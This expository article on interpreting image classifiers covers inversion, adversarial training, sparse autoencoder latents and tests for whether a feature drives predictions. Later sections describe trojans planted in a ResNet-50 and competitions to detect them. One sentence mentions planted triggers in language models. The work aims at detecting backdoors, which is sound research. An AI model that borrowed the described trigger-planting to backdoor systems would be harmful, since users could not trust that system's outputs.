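Leftover noise and null spaces explain the content that doesn't affect the classifier. Something else in the image must raise the class score, and in ordinary networks people usually can't see what it is. It could be a real feature of the class that people don't notice, or a pattern that never occurs in natural images but happens to produce a strong response.

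Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers use features that people don't. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) explains this proposal by saying that the tiny changes that fool a classifier may work by flipping features that really predict the class. Researchers call these features non-robust because a small change to the image can reverse them.

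A feature can reliably identify a class and still be too faint for people to see. Suppose each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a fixed pattern assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel. Photographs of cows contain this pattern at a strength of 0.01, and all other photographs contain its opposite at the same strength. Nobody would notice a shift of 0.01 in a pixel. But if we multiply each pixel by its +1 or −1 and add up the results, the pattern contributes +7.84 for cows and −7.84 for everything else. If each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of only 2.8, because independent variations partly cancel. The sign of the sum then identifies over 99% of the images correctly. An image optimised to raise this sum would show the pattern at full strength and look like static, even though it would accurately show what the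 classifier uses.

Examples of accidental responses are just as easy to construct. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in almost every training image. If black is stored as zero, the gradient for any weight attached to such a pixel is also zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value unless training includes a penalty that shrinks weights. An inversion method can brighten the corners and raise the logit for "7" through these random weights. The image would again look like static, but this time it would reveal nothing about how the classifier recognises a handwritten 7.

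The evidence is mixed on whether the networks are responding to real features. Lukas and colleagues note that many of the tiny changes that fool one network also fool others. Separately trained networks are unlikely to share random weights, so the shared errors more likely come from real features that the networks learned from similar data. The metamers are evidence against this, since other networks mostly misclassify them. But that evidence is weaker than it seems, because the leftover noise in a metamer may disrupt another network even if the metamer also contains a real feature.

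Yin and colleagues provide more direct evidence from CIFAR-10. They optimised images for the class loss alone, and a new network trained on those images learned almost nothing about real photographs. It should have learned more if the images had been full of predictive features, but the images may also have been too similar to one another to learn from, or their pixel statistics too far from those of photographs. The garbage-class experiments also suggest that many of the patterns are dispensable.

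We can tell the two apart by looking for the pattern in photographs. Suppose an inverted image for the class "cow" strongly activates a unit or SAE latent. If a real but faint feature is responsible, the unit or latent should also respond, perhaps weakly, to new photographs, and its response should help predict which of them show cows. If the response is accidental, it should be nearly constant across photographs or vary regardless of whether they show cows. A single inverted image could easily contain both kinds of pattern, so it would be useful to measure how much of the class score comes from each.

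### Why adversarial training should help

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier robust. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss L on images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after the most harmful small change δ:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Each step of robust training first searches for the change to an image, of length at most ε, that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights so that the classifier gives the changed image its correct label. Usually ε is small enough that a person would hardly notice the change.

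The faint cow pattern in the example has a length of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. If ε is 0.5, the search can cancel the pattern and add some of its opposite, so a classifier that relies on it will be wrong during training. A visible horn that covers 50 pixels and differs from its background by 0.5 has a length of about 3.5, so the same search can weaken it by only about a seventh. Adversarial training therefore pushes the classifier away from the pattern and towards the horn.

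Adversarial training should also reduce accidental responses. The search for adversarial examples can brighten the corner pixels of a digit image, which are otherwise always black, so training can correct the random weights attached to them. Clearer inversions after adversarial training therefore don't show which explanation was right for the ordinary classifier.

### What robust networks show when inverted

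Engstrom and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers. They changed the pixels of a source photograph, without using an image prior, until its penultimate-layer activation was close to that of a target photograph.

With the standard network, the result often looked almost the same as the source, so a picture of one thing could have nearly the same activations as a picture of something else. With the robust network, the result resembled the target, whatever the source. This also held for targets from classes the network had never trained on, so the robust network's activations contain more than the minimum needed to choose between its classes. This agrees with what Teterwak and colleagues found when they decoded robust logits.

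In a second test, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the source image and recorded how close it came to the target activation. The search needed only a short distance to reach the target on the standard network, but on the robust network it failed until the limit was much larger than the changes used in training. The effect of adversarial training therefore extends well beyond the small changes it directly covers.

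They also optimised images for single units of the penultimate layer. In the robust network, each unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that pattern. This match is especially useful because it connects the inverted images to natural ones. Without a prior, the standard network's images looked meaningless or very abstract.

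#### What remains unrecognisable

Feather and colleagues ran their metamer test on five adversarially trained vision networks, and people recognised the metamers of all five more often than those of the standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones gave no such benefit, so the benefit depends on choosing the changes that harm the network most. Other networks also classified the robust networks' metamers more accurately, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of the invariances specific to a single network.

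The late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs in every case. The task also overstates how recognisable they are, because someone choosing from 16 options can often guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

More robust networks didn't reliably have metamers that were easier to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One blurred its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and added noise to their output during training. Metamers from the version with blurring were far easier to recognise, mainly in the intermediate layers. This fits Olah and colleagues' suspicion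 that layers that skip or pool positions cause some of the high-frequency patterns in inverted images.

Stretch-and-Squeeze gives another reason for caution. People recognised its images more often for a robust ResNet-50 than for a standard one at every layer. But when the method moved further from the reference in deeper layers, the robust network's images became less recognisable and the standard network's became more recognisable, which narrowed the gap. This robust network had been trained against changes limited in overall size (L2 norm). When Tausani and colleagues used a network trained against changes limited at each pixel (L∞ norm), other robust networks classified its images well at all depths. The remaining problem may therefore depend on which changes the network is trained against.

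#### A robust classifier is a different classifier

These results make robust networks attractive for inversion, but inverting a robust network doesn't explain an ordinary one. Adversarial training changes the weights by discouraging features that may make the ordinary classifier's inversions look strange. If an ordinary classifier recognises cows by a faint pattern and its robust counterpart recognises them by horns, a clear picture of horns shows how the robust network recognises cows, but not how the ordinary one does.

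Even if a robust classifier and an ordinary one were equally accurate, they could label the same photographs correctly for different reasons. In practice, robust networks also tend to be slightly less accurate on unmodified photographs, as we would expect if they had given up some predictive features. It therefore makes sense to both deploy and explain the robust classifier. Someone who has to explain an existing ordinary classifier can use the robust one only as a source of hypotheses.

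### Does robust training untangle features?

If features share directions in activation space, a small change that activates one of them also partly activates others. An attacker might combine enough of these side effects to change the label. On this hypothesis, superposition makes networks vulnerable, and adversarial training should reduce superposition. That would also explain why robust networks invert so well.

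Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with SAEs. They calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many images and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ·log pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one latent has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition. A value above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has units.

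Adversarial training raised the effective number of features in some cases and lowered it in others. Bereska and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The number grew to as much as twice its original value when the task had two classes and fell by up to 60% when it had ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold.

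These results contradict the simple version of the hypothesis, at least as far as SAEs can measure it. The counts depend on the quality of the SAE, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons. Even comparisons can be misleading here, because all the SAEs had the same L1 penalty. If adversarial training changed the overall size of the activations, it could have changed the effective sparsity and therefore the count. Still, the results mean we can't assume that a robust network is easier to decompose because its inverted images are clearer, since it may have more features to find than the ordinary network.

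### Changing the gradient instead of the network

Clearer images may not require a different classifier. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) argue in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that part of the problem is using gradients to interpret a network. They treat the network as a linear map plus a constant, where the map depends on the input image. They send a unit's preferred direction backwards through that map to the pixels and call the result a pullback.

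In layers that switch units on or off, such as ReLU, researchers can also soften the switch during the backward pass. Normally, a unit with an input of −0.1 passes no gradient back, while one at +0.1 passes all of it. Softening the switch lets the unit at −0.1 pass back part of the gradient without changing the network's forward computation. Feather and colleagues made a related change when matching activations just after a ReLU. They let the gradient through for negative inputs as well, because many units started at zero and the search had trouble moving them.

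Satkiewicz and colleagues tested pullbacks on ResNet-50, VGG and a vision transformer called PVT. Replacing gradients with pullbacks improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. When they used pullbacks to alter an image towards a target, sharp, recognisable changes appeared within a few steps, without an image prior.

If these results hold up, ordinary networks respond to more recognisable patterns than gradient-based inversion suggests, and some of the static in the inverted images comes from the search. But the softened backward pass also favours some images over others, much as a prior does. A network could respond to a recognisable horn that a pullback adds and still rely mostly on faint patterns when it classifies photographs.

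## How can one test whether an extracted feature decides real classifications?

An SAE latent that is active on inverted images may not affect how the classifier labels photographs. To find out, researchers can look for photographs that activate the latent, calculate how much it adds to each logit, or change it and see whether the label changes. They can also plant a known feature in a classifier and check whether their method finds it, which tests the method rather than any particular latent.

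### Looking for the latent in photographs

The easiest test is to run many photographs through the classifier and the SAE's encoder and record how often and how strongly the latent activates. If it activates on some of them, viewing photographs sampled from across its whole activation range, as Gorton did, gives a first idea of what it detects.

If the latent doesn't activate on any of 50,000 randomly chosen photographs, we can be 95% confident that it would activate on fewer than about 3 in 50,000 others of the same kind. This bound may not hold for other kinds of images. For example, a latent for one hospital's watermark wouldn't activate on X-rays from other hospitals, no matter how many we tested.

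Activation maximization adds a picture of what drives the latent. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) presents the general method as a way to look beyond the images in the training and test sets. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, applies it to the latents of an SAE, with this objective:

x* = argmax over x of [ φₗ(x) − λ₁·‖x‖² − λ₂·TV(x) ]

Here φₗ(x) is the value of latent l for the image x, and TV is total variation. The search works as it does for a class score, with similar small random shifts and rotations, except that the gradient also passes back through the encoder. For a latent that responded to golf balls, round shapes appeared first, followed by the dimpled texture.

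The encoder's ReLU can prevent this search from starting. The small SAE from the earlier example has the latent ReLU(1.41·h₁ + 1.41·h₂ − 1.41). If the starting image has the activation (0.2, 0.2), the sum inside the ReLU is about −0.85, so the latent is zero and stays zero after any small change, which means its gradient is also zero. Maximising the sum inside the ReLU avoids the zero gradient. Flovik's encoder has no ReLU, so its latents can be negative, and a latent that is strongly negative for a class needs to be minimised instead.

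An optimised image can show a feature clearly while activating it more strongly than normal use ever does. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) optimised images to activate SAE latents of a diffusion model. One image showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The images that most activated this latent shared that diagonal layout but no object or texture, so the pattern was hard to notice without the optimised image. However, the latent reached 10.6 on the optimised image, while its highest value in normal operation was 3 to 4. The optimisation also needed a plausible starting image, which they made by strengthening the latent inside the diffusion model. Without one, the optimisation produced noise.

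Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the pictures by eye and found those of SAE latents much clearer than those of the layer's own channels. This gives some support for visualizing latents rather than channels, although they studied a diffusion model, not a classifier, and tuned the method on only 30 latents.

If the photographs and the picture show the same thing, we have good reason to trust the latent's name, but we still don't know whether the latent affects any label. A picture that looks like noise is less informative, because the search may have failed.

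### Calculating its share of a logit

At the penultimate layer, we can calculate a latent's influence without any further experiment. Let dₗ be the latent's direction and zₗ its value. The SAE writes the activation h as

h = Σₗ zₗ·dₗ + b_dec + e

where b_dec is the decoder's constant and e is the reconstruction error. Multiplying by the weights w_c for class c and adding the constant b_c gives the logit:

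logit_c = Σₗ zₗ·(w_c·dₗ) + w_c·b_dec + w_c·e + b_c

A latent's share of the logit for class c is zₗ·(w_c·dₗ), where zₗ is the latent's value, dₗ is its direction and w_c is the class's weights. Suppose the latent has a value of 3 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the class "cow" has the weights (1, 0.5). The dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the share is 3 × 1 = 3. For a rival class, "horse", with the weights (−0.5, 1), the dot product is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, so the share is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

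The latent raises both logits, but it raises "cow" by 1.5 more than "horse", which multiplies the odds of "cow" against "horse" by about 4.5. Whether this decides the label depends on the image. If the full logits are 6.0 for "cow" and 5.2 for "horse", removing the latent reverses their order, because 1.5 is more than the margin of 0.8. If the margin is 2, the label stays the same. The proportion of photographs on which a latent's effect on the logit difference exceeds the margin is a simple measure of how often it is decisive.

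That measure misses redundant features. Suppose an image is classified as "cow" with a margin of 0.8, and two latents each contribute 0.6 to that margin. Removing either one leaves the label unchanged, but removing both changes it.

#### Where the calculation is inexact

The shares add up to the real logit only if we include the term w_c·e. In the example, the SAE reconstructs the activation as 3·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). If the real activation is (2.2, 2.0), the error e is (0.4, −0.4), which adds 0.2 to the logit for "cow" and subtracts 0.6 from the logit for "horse". With no other constants, the real logits are 3.2 and 0.9, and the latent accounts for 1.5 of the 2.3 gap between them.

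Such errors can be large. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* decomposed the last layer of ResNet-50 with PCA, NMF and k-means, one class at a time, and reports relative errors of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.66. A good SAE should do better, but even an error of a few per cent can still matter on photographs where two classes have close scores.

The same work proves that, at the penultimate layer, simple methods such as multiplying each concept's value by its gradient get the best possible scores on three standard measures of faithfulness. With a linear final layer, this product is the share calculated above. The proof concerns how to rank a given set of concepts, so it doesn't show that the set is the right one. Another SAE could decompose the same activation into different latents and so divide the same logit differently.

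A latent that is zero on every photograph has a share of zero in all their logits, so we can usually discard it, even if its share is large on inverted images. But a latent can be zero even when its direction is present in the activation. For example, the latent with the ReLU above is zero for the activation (0.4, 0.4), which lies exactly along its direction. The SAE's other two latents are also zero, so the whole activation ends up in the error term, where it can still affect the logits. We can therefore discard a latent for being zero on photographs only when the error term has little effect on the photographs' logits.

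#### Shares of a class on real photographs

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses a similar calculation on ImageNet classifiers, with principal components in place of SAE latents. It computes the components separately for each class and writes that class's logit as a constant plus one contribution per component. A person then inspects each component's feature visualization and the training images to which it contributes most.

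Images that show the feature without the object are especially useful. If a component for "cow" contributes strongly on photographs of empty fields, it probably responds to grass and could cause errors. A large contribution on photographs of cows would not have revealed this. The work used an adversarially trained network to find such features and reports that leading ImageNet models share them, so in this case a robust network's features did apply to other networks.

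### Changing the latent

Intervention is usually the strongest evidence, but at the penultimate layer it is partly redundant. If we subtract zₗ·dₗ from the activation and change nothing else, each logit falls by exactly the latent's contribution to it, so the experiment can only confirm the arithmetic. We can learn something new by intervening at earlier layers, because the later layers may ignore the change or respond to it in unexpected ways.

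#### SALVE

Flovik's SALVE, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, is the fullest attempt to connect a latent to a classifier's decisions. It uses ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The SAE decomposes the vector just before the final layer, which has 512 numbers in ResNet-18 and 768 in the transformer.

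Flovik trained the SAEs on the activations of natural images and found the main latent for each class by averaging the codes of that class's images. Flovik then used activation maximization and heat maps to help name the latents. For a photograph of a golf ball, the heat maps showed one latent on the ball's surface and two others on parts of the club.

To test a latent, Flovik permanently edits the final layer's weights:

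w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ·max(0, 1 − α·|cⱼ|)

Here i is the class, j is the unit, cⱼ is the latent direction's entry for that unit, and α sets the strength. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the latent instead. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, the first unit keeps 40% of its weight and the second keeps 20%. In the example, the "cow" logit falls from 3.0 to 0.96 and the "horse" logit falls from 1.5 to 0.12.

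Suppressing the main latent for churches reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on churches to near zero, with little effect on the other nine classes. The same procedure worked for the other classes and for the transformer. Flovik also tested a photograph from outside the dataset that showed both a church and a golf ball, which the classifier labelled "church". Either suppressing the church latent or strengthening the golf ball latent changed the label to "golf ball".

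Another latent responded to tower shapes in both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered the accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, and strengthening it raised the accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the classifier can still recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. The accuracy on chainsaws changed slightly in the opposite direction from that on petrol pumps, so the classifier may treat a tower as evidence against a chainsaw.

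Flovik also measures how much suppression a given photograph can withstand. The critical strength α_crit is the point where the correct class's logit, leaving out its constant, reaches zero. If no weight has yet hit zero, it is

α_crit ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ·hⱼ / Σⱼ |cⱼ|·wⱼ·hⱼ

For the "cow" example, this gives 3.0/2.04, or about 1.47. The exact answer is about 1.67, because the second unit's weight reaches zero at α = 1.25 and only the first unit's weight keeps falling after that. The approximation worked reasonably well for ResNet-18 but poorly for the transformer. In practice, a class can lose earlier, as soon as its logit falls below another class's.

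#### What the edits establish

SALVE's edits convincingly change the classifier, but they are less specific to the latent than the method's name suggests. They weaken every unit with a large entry in the latent's direction, even for an image where the latent is inactive. Suppose the direction is (0.6, −0.8) and the image's activation is (4, 3). Their dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so a latent computed from this product is zero. With the weights (1, 0.5), the edit still cuts the logit from 5.5 to 1.9. Flovik reports no comparison with random directions, which would show how much of the effect comes from weakening important units in general.

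Two baselines also reduced the target class's accuracy to near zero with few side effects. One was an adaptation of ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. It takes the activation from a single image of the target class and changes the weights so that the class's logit on that activation becomes −10. The other, activation steering, leaves the weights unchanged and pushes each activation along the latent's direction while the classifier runs. The ROME baseline worked without an SAE, so disabling a class doesn't require finding its features.

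Flovik also trained ten SAEs from different random starting points. They learned different latents, but suppressing the main latent for a class had almost the same effect each time. This consistency suggests that the edit is reliable, but we would also expect it if each of these latents mainly represented the class itself. Just before the final layer of a ten-class classifier, images of one class already have similar activations, so a "church" latent there may indicate little more than that the classifier has recognised a church.

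The tower latent is better evidence because its effects differ between two classes that both activate it, which one could not have predicted from the labels alone. But it is a single example, and one would still need to compare it with other latents of similar strength.

The latents overlapped more on CIFAR-100 than on Imagenette. One, for example, responded to babies, boys and girls. Suppressing the latent for aquarium fish still lowered the accuracy on that class, but strong suppression affected other classes more than it had on Imagenette. Activation steering had similar side effects, which suggests that the problem was the SAE's latents rather than the editing method. When Flovik trained ResNet-18 in batches of 64 to 128 images instead of 8 to 16, some classes could not be suppressed at any strength.

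#### A latent can mark a feature without carrying it

In the aircraft study, removing any one of eight latents changed no predictions, which is nearly the opposite of SALVE's result. The two results are compatible because SALVE suppressed a class's main latent as strongly as necessary in a classifier with ten easy classes, while the aircraft study removed one of 8,192 latents at a time in a classifier with 70 similar classes.

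*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* also gives results for each latent. One latent mainly marked flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Blurring the area around it changed 54% of predictions, the most for any of the eight latents, but removing the latent itself lowered the correct logit by only 0.012, the smallest drop. A latent can therefore show where the evidence is while carrying hardly any of it. The study suggests removing groups of related latents, which would also detect features that back each other up.

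*LLM Forensics* (2026) found the same gap in language models with triggers that researchers had planted. Single SAE features could often separate texts with the trigger from texts without it almost perfectly, but how well a feature did this was a poor guide to whether it caused the behaviour.

The best way to separate these two roles in an image classifier is to change the photograph first. If the latent seems to respond to grass, one can replace the grass with sand and check whether both the latent and the "cow" logit fall. One can then restore the latent to its original value in the altered photograph's activation. If the logit fell from 8 to 4 and restoring the latent raises it to 7, the latent carries most of the effect. If the logit rises only to 4.1, the grass matters, but the classifier uses it mostly through other directions.

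If changing the grass changes neither the label nor the margin across many photographs, the latent's name is wrong or the feature doesn't matter for that class. If the label stays the same but the margin shrinks, the result is harder to interpret, because other features may have been enough to produce the label in those photographs.

### Planting a feature and trying to recover it

Nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary classifier uses, so the other tests have no known answer to check against. Researchers can provide one by training the classifier to rely on a feature they choose.

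#### A white patch that gives away the class

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white 4 × 4 pixel patch to every training image, in a different position for each class, so that a classifier could learn the patch's position and ignore the rest of the image. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and tested each network on images with and without the patch.

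Accuracy was nearly perfect with the patch and much lower without it. The difference was largest for the vision transformers and smallest for the convolutional networks. Longer training and higher learning rates made the classifiers rely on the patch more.

Suhail and Sethi then inverted the classifiers with the version of their generator designed to produce images like the training data. The images from the convolutional networks showed coherent objects, those from the fully connected networks showed a mixture, and those from the transformers were distorted and dominated by traces of the patch. This order matches the accuracy results, which is encouraging. But Suhail and Sethi judged the images by eye and didn't report how often the patch appeared in the right place. They also didn't use an SAE.

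The traces could have two other causes. The cross that specifies which class the generator should draw could produce them, since its position, like the patch's, depends on the class. This generator is also meant to reproduce training images, so it might include a patch that the classifier had encoded but never used. A good control would be a classifier trained on images with the patch in random positions unrelated to the class. If patches appear just as clearly in that classifier's inversions, they aren't evidence that a classifier relies on them.

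In a stricter version of the experiment, someone who doesn't know which position belongs to which class would look at the inverted images for each of ten classes and match them to ten marked positions. Guessing would get one in ten right on average, so even a modestly accurate method could clearly beat chance.

#### Trojans in an ImageNet classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a larger test with trojans, which are faults planted in a network so that a particular trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong output. They planted twelve in a ResNet-50 by changing about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style trigger and one in 1,500 for each natural-object trigger. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

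| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers work |
|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the image | A smiley face makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | A jaguar style makes any photograph a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork makes any photograph a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers then tried to reveal the triggers with nine methods that create or assemble images, seven from earlier work and two new. Each method supplied ten images per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people picked correctly less than 50% of the time with every method, and none of the methods could reveal the style triggers.

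The method of Olah and colleagues, which Geirhos and colleagues used in their sanity check, was among the least successful. The best methods optimise a patch to fool the classifier when added to other photographs, and use an image generator to keep the patch recognisable. This makes sense, because a trojan is such a patch or object. People scored highest when shown the pictures from all nine methods together, but the margin was not statistically significant.

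Casper and colleagues also tried something close to extracting features in their benchmark. They ran ordinary photographs through the network, doubled the activation of each unit in the penultimate layer in turn, and visualized the ten units that raised the target class's logit most on average. They found these images less helpful than visualizations of the class logit itself, and suggest that the trigger acts through several units at once and that many of the chosen units were unrelated to it.

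If a feature is spread across several penultimate units, an SAE might help by finding the combination. It wouldn't fix the problem of selecting units by the average effect of doubling them on ordinary photographs. Doubling a penultimate unit raises a logit by exactly the amount that unit already contributes, so this method ranks units by their average contribution. Ordinary photographs rarely contain the trigger for a rare feature, so its average is low even if it is decisive when present. Suppose an SAE latent for forks adds 5 to the "cicada" logit on one photograph in 1,000 and nothing on the rest. Its average contribution is 0.005, far below that of a latent that adds 0.1 on every photograph. To find rare but decisive features, we should look at a latent's contribution on the photographs where it is active.

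#### Later results

A competition in 2024 invited new methods. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a method called RFLA-Gen2 beat the earlier best score of 49%. Teams could also try to identify four further triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. These triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of photographs.

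| Method | How it works | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Finds natural patches that resemble synthetic ones | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimises pixels for the class, with a weak prior | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimises a trigger, then uses CLIP and a diffusion model to clarify it | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures the classifier's sensitivity to words | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains a generator to make patches that fool the classifier | 4 of 4 |

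This is a much better result than in 2023, but style triggers remained hard to find, and the teams could use any means they liked, including their own judgement. Both methods that found all four triggers also compared the faulty classifier with a clean one. *TextCAVs* (2024), for example, turns words into directions in the classifier's activation space, and according to the competition report, its automatic version looks for words that affect the faulty network more than an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. Someone who finds a strange latent in an ordinary classifier usually has no clean copy of the classifier for comparison.

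Prototype Generation is the closest of these methods to ordinary inversion. Its developers found that when they maximised the class logit, stronger, natural features of the class tended to obscure the trojan. They changed the objective, but the natural features still often dominated. A feature's absence from inverted images is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

Finding planted features shows that a method can detect features of that kind. This is a reason to take its other findings seriously, but it doesn't show that any particular finding in another classifier is correct. Trojans are probably easier to find than naturally learned features because, as Casper and colleagues point out, training tends to make the link between trigger and label unusually strong. A method that fails to find trojans is unlikely to do better on an unknown watermark.

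### Joining the tests

Suppose an SAE latent is active on inverted cows, as in the 2024 experiment, and seems to respond to grass. The tests fit together like this:

1. Check the method on a planted feature. Train a classifier with a known shortcut, invert it, apply the SAE, and count how often a latent for the shortcut appears. Repeat with the same mark placed at random, so that it is useless for the label.
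2. Encode a large set of photographs. Record how often the latent is active, at what strengths, and how much the reconstruction error changes the logits. If the latent is silent and the error has little effect, stop here: the latent may explain the inverted images, but not the labels of photographs.
3. Name the latent from photographs across its whole range, and compare them with a picture from activation maximization.
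4. Calculate its share of each logit on the photographs where it is active. Report how often the share exceeds the margin between the top two classes, for the latent alone and together with related ones.
5. Remove the grass from photographs of cows and measure the change in the latent and the logits. Then restore the latent and see how much of the change disappears.
6. Add grass to photographs of other classes. If the classifier relies on it, the logit for "cow" should rise relative to the others.

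Steps 4 to 6 need comparisons with other latents of similar strength and with equally large changes elsewhere in the photograph. Repeating the whole sequence with different random seeds for the generator and the SAE would show whether the latent arose by chance in training.

Researchers have carried out several of these steps separately. SALVE and the aircraft study named latents from photographs and tested their influence, but both started with SAEs trained on photographs. SNAFUE comes closest to connecting synthetic images with natural ones. It creates patches that fool the classifier, uses the classifier's activations to find similar natural patches, and pastes these into photographs to see which change the label. However, it compares whole activations without separating them into latents.

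Nobody seems to have reported steps 2 to 6 for a latent first seen in inverted images, or measured how often an SAE recovers a planted feature from a classifier's inverted images. Small networks would be enough for a first attempt, since Suhail and Sethi have already trained both digit classifiers with a planted patch and generators to invert them.
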